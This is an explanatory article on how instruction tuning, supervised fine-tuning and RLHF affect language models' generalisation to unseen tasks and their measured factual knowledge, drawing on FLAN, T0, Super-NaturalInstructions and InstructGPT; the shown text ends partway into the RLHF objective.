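# Instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF: generalisation to new tasks and effects on measured knowledge

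## Stored, elicited and measured knowledge in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and most of the facts it can later produce come from this stage. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Any further training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example prompts paired with the responses the model should give; instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks, each described in words; and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people prefer.

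Post-training often changes how many factual questions a model answers correctly. Although this change is easy to measure, it is hard to interpret because training may have added facts to the model, damaged facts it already held, or changed only how readily it produces them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the model works and exactly what a test score measures.

### Predicting text

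A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, its billions of numerical parameters, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training lowers this quantity:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

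Facts get into the weights because they improve the network's predictions, although the loss has no term for truth or helpfulness. For example, a network that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has a lower loss than one that does not.

The same objective explains why base models respond oddly to questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question, a list of exam options or a complaint, and a base model continues the text in whichever way its training makes probable. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several such cases. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog,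 GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. When the prompt asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four options labelled A to D, as in an exam. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So the model often has the ability to answer, but a bare question doesn't reliably elicit it.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) discuss the influential idea that text predictors can answer questions because predicting text gives them implicit practice at many tasks. From a web forum, for instance, a model can learn the format of question and answer. They add that some of the practice is probably quite explicit, since many websites list trivia questions followed by their answers, the same data one would choose to train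 a model on trivia.

### Ways of asking

Because a base model continues whatever text it is given, its answer depends heavily on what comes before the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the standard terms for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and no solved examples. In few-shot prompting, it also gets solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their tests, before the new case. Neither setting changes the model's weights, because the examples are only more text for it to continue. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction can leave the expected format unclear even to a person. Their example is a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which could take many reasonable forms.

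An evaluator must also choose how to turn a model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated draws can give different answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is a single token with a probability of 10%, and the most probable token is a wrong answer with a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding will always return the wrong answer, but eight independent samples will include the right one at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) treats many factual errors as cases like this, in which the right answer is among the improbable outputs and a wrong greedy answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

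The usual test of factual knowledge is closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from its weights alone, without documents or search. Two common question sets are TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google). Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen.

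### The usual order of training

Most current assistants go through four stages, though developers merge, repeat or skip some of them.

1. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text, and yields the base model.
2. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on prompts paired with good responses.
3. Preference training uses people's comparisons between outputs to make the preferred kind more likely, in RLHF by way of a reward model that predicts those comparisons.
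4. Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards has the model attempt questions whose answers a program or another model can check, and reinforces the attempts that turn out right.

Ouyang and colleagues stopped after preference training when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

### Three senses of "knowledge"

Stored knowledge consists of the facts in a model's weights that some prompt, sampling method or small amount of training could bring out. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it knows or can do, whether by prompting, sampling or fine-tuning, and elicited knowledge is what a given method brings out. Measured knowledge is the model's score on a test under one particular procedure, including the rule that decides which outputs count as correct. The score therefore depends on the weights, the elicitation method and the scoring rule, and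 it can change a lot when only one of them changes.

Nobody can look up stored knowledge directly, because a model's weights contain no index of facts. Researchers have tried to detect facts in a model's internal states instead of its answers, but these methods are also indirect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question how reliably such methods show whether a model encodes a fact.

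Under this definition, a model stores a fact if at least one suitable procedure would bring it out. One convincing success is therefore good evidence that the model stores the fact, while even many failures leave open the possibility that a different prompt would have worked. Successes also need checking, because a model can guess correctly (one time in four on a four-option test), infer the answer from other facts, or get the answer from the procedure itself. This last possibility is the greatest concern with fine-tuning, since training that brings out old facts can also teach new ones.

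Calderon and colleagues built a test around this asymmetry. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote several prompts for each. For every prompt they drew eight responses and computed g, the share of gradable responses that were correct. Two of the prompts reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name, and the second of these ends with a question. A fact counts as encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two. Another four prompts are plain questions, which for the Oasis fact means two asking for the place given the band and two asking for the band given the place. A fact counts as known only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four. To limit guessing and inference, they selected facts that are hard to guess and did not allow step-by-step reasoning in the encoding test.

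By these measures GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest of the 13 models tested, encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 26–34% directly. In models built to reason before they answer, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The smallest model in the study, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, so a wrong answer from such a small model may well mean that the fact is missing.

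The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact needs one success to count as encoded but four to count as known, so an encoded fact adds to the gap even if the model misses only one of the four questions. A fact whose correct answer never rises above 10% probability would count as not encoded, although repeated sampling would produce that answer often enough. These points don't overturn the finding, but they show that even a careful estimate of stored knowledge depends on how it is measured.

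Measured knowledge also depends on whether a question asks the model to recall an answer or recognise it, so one accuracy figure can't capture both. In the same study, most models were worse at producing the answer to a reversed question (the band, given the club) than to a direct one, but they recognised the right answer among four options equally well in either direction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also separates recall from recognition and finds that they emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

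### One base model, two very different scores

An older experiment shows how large these effects can be. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. For each test they used a version whose tuning data left out that kind of task. They scored translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and closed-book questions by the percentage of correct answers. The results below come from the paper's full tables, with the number of solved examples in brackets.

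| Test | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 (5) | 35.5 | 38.0 (9) |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia subset (%) | 21.9 | 63.3 (10) | 66.5 | 66.5 (16) |
| TriviaQA, full development set (%) | 18.4 | 55.1 (10) | 55.0 | 57.2 (16) |
| Natural Questions (%) | 3.2 | 22.1 (5) | 18.6 | 27.2 (16) |

Instruction tuning raises the model's zero-shot score for French translation from 7.2 to 35.5. The untuned model reaches 34.7, with no change to its weights, when the prompt contains five solved translations. Five sentence pairs are far too few to teach a language, so nearly all of the French must have been in the base model already, even though its zero-shot score was low. The examples alone raise the score by 27.5 points, compared with 28.3 for tuning. The difference of 0.8 is smaller than the variation between different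 wordings of the instruction, which had a standard deviation of 1.3.

TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, shows the same effect. On the Wikipedia subset, the base model scores 21.9% with no examples and 63.3% with ten, while the tuned model scores 66.5% with none. On the full development set the two are level, at 55.1% and 55.0%. The ten solved questions mainly supply a pattern to continue: a question, then a short answer, then a stop. They don't contain the answers to the thousands of other questions in the test.

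Natural Questions fits this pattern less well. Five examples raise the base model's score almost sevenfold, to 22.1%, with no change to its weights. The instruction-tuned model scores only 18.6% without examples, so on this test tuning brought out less of the base model's knowledge than examples did. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help most where the range of possible outputs is large, as in closed-book question answering, perhaps because they make the expected format clear.

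The base model would probably have scored higher zero-shot with prompts better suited to it. Wei and colleagues used prompts that others had optimised for GPT-3, without adapting them, while the tuned model got instructions of the kind it had trained on. They explain that the base model was unsuited to natural instructions, which is a fair reason, but the zero-shot comparison therefore changes the prompt as well as the weights. The choice of prompt can also distort comparisons between base models. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored about three times as high as LaMDA-PT with no examples (64.3% against 21.9%), but the gap was much smaller with examples (71.2% against 63.3%), even though GPT-3 had 64 examples and LaMDA-PT had ten.

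### What a gain after fine-tuning could mean

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to elicit through prompts. It argued that post-training had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues support the claim about computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Such a small amount of training limits how much a model can learn, but it could still have learned some new facts, since a single fact takes very little text to state.

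The scores in Wei and colleagues' tables also can't show whether tuning added knowledge or changed access to it. Two models that each answer 55% of the questions correctly may get different ones right, so tuning could have added some facts and made others inaccessible without changing the total. On Natural Questions, the tuned model with 16 examples scores 5.1 points higher than the base model with five. Some of that gain may be new knowledge, some may be better access to old knowledge, and some may come from the eleven extra examples. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how much of the gain consists of facts that the base model could not have produced under any reasonable prompt.

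## Instruction tuning and performance on unseen tasks

Early research on instruction tuning relied on tests of cross-task generalisation, meaning better performance on kinds of task that were absent from the fine-tuning data. A higher score on such tasks is easier to interpret. If a model is fine-tuned on summaries and translations and then answers trivia questions better, it probably didn't learn the trivia from the fine-tuning examples.

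### Turning datasets into instructions

By 2021, researchers had built hundreds of datasets for training and testing language software on particular tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Instruction tuning reuses these datasets in four steps.

1. Collect datasets that cover many kinds of task.
2. Write several templates for each dataset. A template is a piece of wording with gaps, which a program fills from each row of the dataset to make a prompt and a target response.
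3. Mix the resulting examples, with a cap on each dataset so that the largest ones don't crowd out the rest.
4. Train the base model to produce each target response when given its prompt.

Natural language inference (NLI) is a common task in these collections. Each row has a premise, a hypothesis and a label that records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, a row might have the premise "A dog is running along a beach", the hypothesis "An animal is outdoors" and the label "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. The table shows two training examples made from this row. The first uses wording from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, and the second uses an invented template that reverses the task.

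| Template | Prompt | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}? | If "A dog is running along a beach" is true, is it also true that "An animal is outdoors"? | Yes |
| Write a sentence that must be true if this one is: {premise} | Write a sentence that must be true if this one is: "A dog is running along a beach" | An animal is outdoors |

The training loss resembles the pretraining loss, but it usually counts only the response. Write I for the tokens of the instruction and C₁ to C_n for the tokens of the completion, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) does. Supervised fine-tuning then lowers this quantity:

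L_SFT = −[log p(C₁ | I) + log p(C₂ | I, C₁) + … + log p(C_n | I, C₁, …, C_n₋₁)]

The prompt affects every prediction but adds no terms to the loss, so the model isn't trained to write instructions. Developers therefore sometimes measure their data in supervised tokens, which are the tokens in the assistant's responses. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, describes one fine-tuning set as 264,612 conversations with 82.25 million supervised tokens.

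If the target in the first example is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the probability rises to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.11. It falls by the same amount whether the model has learned to reply with one word, learned to compare the two sentences, or learned that a dog is an animal. The loss therefore doesn't show which of these the model has learned, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out.

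### FLAN and held-out clusters

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter model whose scores appeared in the previous section, and named the result FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. They took 62 datasets, capped each at 30,000 examples, and wrote ten templates for each. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task.

They then sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, NLI or closed-book question answering. To test NLI, they trained a version of the model without the NLI cluster. They also left out the paraphrase cluster, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to NLI. Each cluster they tested needed its own tuned model. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that leaving out only the test dataset could inflate the result, because training on one question-answering dataset might help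 with another.

Without examples in the prompt, FLAN scored higher than GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and higher than GPT-3 with examples on 10. Both counts use the template that did best on separate development data for each dataset. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, because GPT-3 is a different base model with different pretraining. Comparing FLAN with its own base model avoids this problem, although on TriviaQA, giving the base model a few solved examples closed nearly all of the gap with FLAN without any tuning.

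Tuning helped where the base model had trouble working out what to write, but did little for tasks that already look like ordinary text to continue. On seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), many of them posed as unfinished sentences or passages, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the same as the pretraining objective. Bosma and Wei report that tuning improved on zero-shot prompting in all but four of the 25 tests, and those four would all be among these seven.

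Training on a wider variety of tasks improved performance on unseen ones. The researchers held out NLI, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning, and tuned models on one to seven of the other task clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven.

### Why model size gave conflicting results

Model size mattered more than Wei and colleagues expected. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that a small model might use all its capacity on the roughly 40 training tasks, while a larger one has capacity left to learn to follow instructions. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still repeats this result and the suggested explanation.

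*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* appeared at almost the same time and reported the opposite result for T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers trained a single model and held out four kinds of task: NLI, coreference, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times as large, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved on its base model.

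If anything, the comparison between T0 and GPT-3 favoured GPT-3. T0's figures are medians over all the prompts for a dataset, whereas GPT-3's published figures come from one prompt each. When T0's developers tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on a natural language inference dataset with two possible answers, it scored 58.8% with the published prompt and a median of 52.96%, close to chance, with the other nine.

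T0's developers suggest that the disagreement over size may come from differences in the base models and in the variety of the prompts. T0 is built on T5, which has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the response, and which was pretrained mostly to fill in missing pieces of text. LaMDA-PT has only a decoder and was pretrained only to predict the next token. Thirty-six contributors wrote T0's prompts, including one for detecting duplicate questions in which the user poses as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two posts. Raising the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved T0's median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, while Wei and colleagues saw almost no benefit from extra templates. T0's developers left a full test of both explanations to others.

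Later work makes the capacity explanation unlikely. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks. Every model except the smallest kept improving on a held-out test as tasks were added, up to the full set. The second smallest has about 250 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth of the size at which FLAN's method did harm, yet it benefited from more than 40 times as many tasks.

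The base model's design can't be the whole explanation either. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned LLaMA-7B, which, like LaMDA-PT, predicts the next token. Its accuracy on unseen classification tasks rose from 4.4% to 59.2%. Much of this increase must come from answering in an acceptable form, since random guessing among the permitted labels scores about 43%. FLAN's evaluation wouldn't have shown that improvement, because it ranked the permitted answers by probability, so the base model could never give an invalid one. But T0 improved at 3 billion parameters even though its evaluation also ranked answers. The harm that Wei and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters therefore seems specific to their base models, data and prompts, and nobody has established which of these caused it.

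### More tasks and more kinds of prompt

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of tasks from dozens to 1,616, covering 76 task types and 55 languages. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of correct and incorrect answers. The team tuned T5 on 757 of the English tasks to make Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks from categories absent from the training set. They also excluded training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task.

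The results are ROUGE-L scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Every model got the task definition and two solved examples.

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L on unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
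| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Adding training tasks helped far more than adding examples per task. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, but going beyond about 64 examples per task did not improve it. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5 with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

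T0 scored only 2.1 points higher than untuned T5, which is surprising for a model that had competed with GPT-3. Wang and colleagues suspected that their long task definitions were too different from the prompts T0 had trained on. Kung and Peng later found that only 65% of T0's answers to the classification tasks were permitted labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, its accuracy on these tasks rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, and its overall ROUGE-L from 32.3 to 40.7. The weights were the same, so much of T0's apparent failure to generalise was a failure to answer in the expected form. The restriction didn't affect tasks that call for free text, where T0 still scored far below a much smaller Tk-Instruct model (27.4 against 42.2).

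Google then instruction-tuned PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, on more than 1,800 tasks to produce Flan-PaLM (Wei and Tay, 2022, *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*). Some prompts included solved examples, and some target responses worked through the problem before giving the answer. This tuning took 0.2% as much computation as PaLM's pretraining. Performance on four sets of unseen tasks rose with both model size (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) and the number of training tasks.

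One of the four sets was MMLU, a standard test of knowledge made up of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Longpre and colleagues used it to find out which parts of the Flan-PaLM method mattered, removing them one at a time when training a 3-billion-parameter T5 model.

| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot (%) | MMLU, few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 |
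| Without prompts that contain solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without turned-around tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| FLAN's 2021 data alone | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions alone | 35.6 | 31.1 |

The turned-around tasks account for 8.6 points in the zero-shot column. These tasks reuse rows from existing datasets, for example by giving the model the answer and asking for the question, so they add few new facts. The base model is also the same throughout. A difference of this size on a test of knowledge therefore probably comes more from how the tuning data presents its contents than from the facts in it.

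The individual results are less consistent than the MMLU column suggests. Removing the prompts with solved examples raised the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 26.2% to 27.6%. As the number of training tasks increased, scores on tasks included in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, while scores on held-out tasks kept rising.

### What current open recipes have kept

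Most leading developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, but some groups release complete recipes. Two of the most detailed are *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), both from the Allen Institute for AI. They still use a broad mixture of tasks and limit large datasets, but much of the data now consists of real conversations with chatbots and problems written by language models, and stronger models write many of the target responses.

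FLAN data is still used, but in smaller proportions. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists 100,000 FLAN examples among about 320,000 in the Tülu 2 mixture, and 89,000 among about 930,000 in Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* lists no FLAN data for the supervised fine-tuning of its reasoning model, but 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts in that model's preference training come from FLAN.

Recipes from 2026 widen the range of tasks further. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers mathematics, software engineering, tool use and role-playing in a single stage of supervised fine-tuning. *InfiX-V1* (2026) adds web search and multi-step work with tools, and its developers check examples by applying fixed rules, running code and having other models grade them. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model small enough to run on a phone, divides the data into 1,511 categories and uses them to set quotas, an elaborate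 version of FLAN's cap on each dataset.

The rules for keeping tests separate from training data have become looser. *Tulu 3* counts a test question as overlapping with the training data if more than half of its tokens are in eight-token sequences it shares with a single training prompt. The team removed datasets that overlapped with more than 2% of any test in its "unseen" group. For tests used during development, it sometimes removed only the matching examples. These checks catch copied questions but not similar tasks, some of which the team added deliberately. It created 29,980 examples covering all 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required number of paragraphs, so a high IFEval score for Tülu 3 is no evidence of cross-task generalisation.

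Experiments with these mixtures show both narrow and broad effects. When the Tülu 3 team removed the mathematics data, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 76.2% to 64.1%, while MMLU barely changed (62.1% to 62.2%). In an early test reported in *Olmo 3*, adding examples of precise instruction-following to a starting mixture of reasoning data raised IFEval from 35.7% to 70.4%, as intended, but also raised MMLU from 52.4% to 64.1%. Adding safety examples instead raised MMLU only to 53.8%, so the amount of added data doesn't explain the gain.

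Examples about following constraints on a response probably didn't teach the model exam knowledge in 57 subjects. More likely, the model gave more answers in a form the scoring program could read, or made better use of knowledge it already had. A single comparison on an intermediate checkpoint can't distinguish between those two explanations.

### Instructions or answer formats?

Researchers usually explain gains on unseen tasks by saying that the model learns to understand instructions. Bosma and Wei wrote that FLAN "becomes good at following instructions in general", and *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still attributes such results to "understanding the instruction". T0's developers, however, took no position on why prompts help, and cited earlier work questioning whether the meaning of a prompt matters as much as researchers assumed.

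Kung and Peng tested the explanation by removing or corrupting parts of the instructions. They used the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. In one experiment, they reduced the definition of each classification task to its list of permitted labels and removed the definitions of free-text tasks entirely. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as models given full definitions, with anywhere from 10 to 800 training examples per task. In another experiment, they trained models with misleading examples, which had the right format but the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but correct examples had a slight advantage at 200.

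Tuning on a single example per task raised the share of classification answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Choosing a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so at this small scale the model seemed to have learned which answers were allowed but very little about which was right. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points better than guessing.

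These results are strong evidence that format accounts for much of the measured gain, but they don't show that models ignore instructions. The prompts with stripped definitions still contained two solved examples from which a model could work out the task, and the prompts with a misleading example still contained the full definition. Misleading examples lowered scores when they appeared in the test prompts, so the tuned models were using the examples they saw. The larger LLaMA-7B also scored much better than guessing on classification, with 59.2% using full definitions and 56.6% using stripped ones. Kung and Peng tested no models above 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the base model may already have some understanding of instructions.

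Wei and colleagues, who developed FLAN, had already trained two versions of a far larger model without instructions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, so a translation example consisted of an English sentence followed by a French one. The other was trained with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. On four held-out task clusters, both did substantially worse than the version trained with instructions. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to produce FLAN's results, and the wording of the instructions also contributes.

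One weakness of this reply is that the model trained on bare inputs was tested with instructions, a style of prompt it had never seen in tuning. It needed the instructions to know which task to perform, but some of its deficit may come from that mismatch. The version trained with dataset names avoids the problem, because the researchers also tested it with names, but the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives little information about the task.

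Differences in the use of solved examples help reconcile the two sets of experiments. FLAN's test prompts contained none, so the instruction was the only guide to the task. Kung and Peng's prompts contained one or two, which left less for a definition to add. Results from Wang and colleagues for a 3-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Without solved examples, a model trained with short task names scored 21.2 when tested with the same names and 33.3 when tested with full definitions, which it had never seen in tuning. A model both trained and tested with definitions scored 45.0. About half of the improvement therefore came from a base model's existing ability to use a description, and the other half from training with definitions. With two solved examples in both training and testing, definitions raised the score by only 5 points, from 49.3 to 54.3.

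The skill also depends closely on the kind of prompt used in training. A model trained on prompts with one solved example and no definition scored only 22.1 when it was given a definition alone. It should have scored higher if it had learned to follow task descriptions in general.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, provide only weak support for Kung and Peng. They tuned Qwen and Llama models on 122,806 examples after deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words in the instructions. Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 74.3% on MMLU before tuning, and the same after tuning on either clean instructions or only garbled ones. The MMLU prompts contained five solved examples, which were evidently enough for the base model to perform well without tuning, so clean instructions produced no gain that garbling could remove. Most of the garbling also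 changed only a quarter of the words, which usually leaves the task recognisable.

### Similarity between training and test data

Some of the benefit on unseen tasks might come from training examples that resemble the test examples. He, Ding and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The Right Time Matters* by changing the order of the training data. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on examples from 1,600 tasks and measured its loss on 225 others, which is lower when the model gives the reference answers more probability. They judged how similar examples were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

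The loss on unseen tasks fell fastest, and reached the lowest level, when training began with the examples most similar to the test data. It fell least when those examples came last, and random order gave a result in between. In a further experiment, the researchers compared a run that ended with similar data to one that included none. The two losses were close until about step 950, when the first run reached the similar examples and its loss dropped further. Ordering individual examples by similarity also worked better than ordering whole tasks, which suggests that the boundaries people draw between tasks matter less for training than the similarity of individual examples.

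He and colleagues conclude that generalisation after instruction tuning is not truly zero-shot, because it depends on similarity between individual training and test examples. Their evidence supports a role for similarity but doesn't establish what kind matters. Loss can fall because the model better predicts the style and length of the reference answers or because it gets more answers right. They used only one base model and a few runs, and they say their similarity measures lack a strong theoretical basis. In their other tests, most of the improvement came very early, within the first 160 examples on one dataset, which is hard to explain as the gradual learning of many separate skills.

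Shared vocabulary can't be the main cause of generalisation to unseen tasks, because the gains also transfer between Korean and English. Han, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, tuned multilingual T5 models on Korean tasks and tested them on unseen English ones, and then did the reverse. On average, the tuned models beat the untuned model by 20.7% on the English tasks and 13.6% on the Korean tasks, and on several tasks they did nearly as well as models tuned in the test language. Results improved further when the training or test prompts were written in a matching language and style. So the models carried over something about both the tasks and the way the prompts posed them.

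### What counts as an unseen task

Researchers variously call a test "unseen" when it contains new examples from a dataset used in tuning, a new dataset for a task used in tuning, or a type of task left out of tuning entirely. FLAN's held-out clusters meet the last and strictest of these standards, but their tasks can still share an answer format with the tuning data. For example, a version of FLAN that never trained on NLI had still been trained to choose from a list of answers, because its classification prompts included the permitted options, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews.

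No standard division of tasks avoids this. T0's developers call the sorting of language tasks "fuzzy" and note that datasets labelled as commonsense range from school science to American cultural norms, so they grouped datasets mainly by format rather than by the skill required. Neither team could control what was in the base model's pretraining data, although T0's developers did search T5's pretraining text for leaked test data.

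Learning the answer format helps a model most when the scoring program rejects badly formed answers, because it then raises the score without any improvement in judgement. Scoring the model on which permitted answer it gives the highest probability removes much of this advantage. T0's developers used this method on its held-out datasets, and T0 still beat its base model on all of them. It also beat GPT-3 on NLI, which the base model did not. These gains are better evidence of cross-task generalisation than Tk-Instruct's, which include the benefit of learning to give permitted answers. T0's gains could still partly reflect a better-balanced preference among words such as "yes" and "no".

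The same caution applies to MMLU, which Longpre and colleagues treat as held out. Their tuning mixture contained no MMLU questions but included other question-answering tasks, some of them multiple-choice. A rise in MMLU score after such training may come from practice at picking an option, so by itself it is weak evidence of how many facts the model stores.

Changing the instructions themselves is a more direct test of instruction-following. The Olmo 3 team used IFEval during development and kept IFBench, which tests other constraints, as an unseen test. *Olmo 3* reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model for everyday chat scored 87.7% on IFEval and 29.7% on IFBench. IFBench's constraints may be harder to satisfy, which would explain some of the gap. But the high score on familiar constraints doesn't show that the model can follow any precise instruction.

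## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good response to every prompt. In RLHF, people compare two responses instead, which is often easier than writing an expert one. RLHF gives the model a score for its own output rather than a text to copy, so it can change which answers the model gives without showing it new facts.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

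Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labellers, to write and compare responses. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Training had three steps.

1. Labellers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The team used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which gives any response a numerical score.
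3. The fine-tuned model responded to about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The last step used 256,000 responses, or about eight per prompt. No one checked responses for factual errors during this step, so any pressure towards truth had to come from the labellers' earlier rankings. The team had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, but for the final evaluations it told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

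### The reward model

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The difference between two scores determines a predicted probability that a labeller would prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36. Training lowers the average loss over these pairs, where y_w is the response that the labeller ranked higher and y_l the one ranked lower:

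L_RM = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged.

The reward model's loss has no separate term for truth. If labellers can't tell a right date from a wrong one and choose the better-written response, the model learns to give good writing high scores. Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, which limited how accurate the reward model could be. The model predicted the preferences of the labellers it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy.

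### The penalised objective and its optimum

Maximising the score alone would be risky, because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning:

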